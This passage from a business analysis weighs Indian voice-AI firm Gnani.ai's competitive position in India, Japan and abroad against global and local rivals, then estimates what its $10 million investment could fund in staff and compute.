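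Japan has real demand for voice AI because it is short of workers. GSMA's *A new project utilising insights from DX (Digital Transformation)* (2025) cites estimates that the shortage will reach 6.44 million by 2030. Gnani.ai would be competing there with the telecom company KDDI and its call-centre venture Altius Link, which are already combining speech recognition with generative AI to meet this demand. It would also face the American phone-software company Dialpad, which has its own Japanese models and a partnership with SoftBank, and could afford to give Japanese customers its AI features at no extra charge until April 2026.

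### Cheap general models against local service

The case against Gnani.ai is that general voice models are improving quickly and getting cheaper, so a specialist's lead won't last. For example, the makers of the Japanese agent built it in six weeks without training a speech model. ElevenLabs' growth in Hindi and Tamil suggests that specialists can lose their lead in India too. ElevenLabs' latest model covers 14 Indian languages, and the company plans to add the rest of the 22 official ones.

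Gnani.ai's best answer to larger competitors is that banks buy a working service, not just a model. Gopalan told Business Today (2026) that what matters is "what works at scale", where delay, cost and reliability decide whether a product survives. A survey by the Indian technology association Nasscom and the voice software company Krisp supports him. Only 13% of organisations had scaled voice AI across several kinds of customer contact, while 31% had reached limited production, according to IANS's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India as 31 pc of firms* (2026). About 41% combined their own staff with outside partners, and another 29% were developing systems jointly with partners. Most buyers evidently need help, which a company with engineers in Bengaluru who know how Indian banks work can provide.

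But large suppliers can work with local companies too. *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the network attracted about 2,500 companies in four months and has $150 million in funding. One of them is NxtGen (2026), an Indian provider of cloud and managed services. An Indian bank that wants OpenAI's technology can now sign a contract with an Indian company that knows its systems. NxtGen can learn about debt collection even if it knows less about it than Gnani.ai does.

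Outside India, the argument for choosing a local provider also works against Gnani.ai. The Indonesian lender Adira Finance has used voice agents from AI Rudder (2026) for more than three years to call its customers, the work Gnani.ai does best. Singapore's WIZ.AI counts the venture arms of Japanese and Thai banks among its shareholders, according to its release *Voice agent pioneer WIZ.AI raises tens of millions in Series B*. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, offers voice agents for Saudi dialects and for Arabic mixed with English, according to Telecompaper's *Humain Voice debuts as Arabic-first speech AI*. Gopalan argues that Indian buyers should choose Gnani.ai because a country should have its own AI, and an official in Riyadh could give the same reason for choosing Humain.

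Gnani.ai's advantage is therefore most believable in Indian finance and weakest in Japan. Resellers such as those it is recruiting in the Middle East would supply some of the local knowledge it lacks, but would take part of the revenue.

### What $10 million can buy

Gnani.ai says on *We Build Voice AI that Works in the Real World* that it has more than 250 staff. Dividing its FY25 costs of about ₹50.7 crore by 250 gives roughly ₹20 lakh ($22,000) a person, counting all expenses, including computing. At that rate, the $10 million (₹94 crore) would pay for about 150 more people for three years. Specialists in speech models cost more, and if each cost ₹50 lakh a year, the money would pay for about 60 over the same period.

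Staff abroad would use up the money faster. A team of ten in Tokyo or Dubai might cost $1.5 million a year, assuming $150,000 a person, including travel and office space. Four such teams, one for each foreign market that Gopalan listed in February, would spend the whole $10 million in 20 months and leave nothing for engineering.

Processor time is relatively affordable. The ₹94 crore investment would buy 6.9 million hours at the government's price of ₹136 an hour, or 2.7 million at the published market rate of ₹352.50. That is enough to run 300 to 790 processors for a year. One training run of the promised 14-billion-parameter model would take about 470,000 hours and cost ₹6–17 crore. But Gnani.ai has little reason to spend much of the investment on processor time while its free government allotment lasts.
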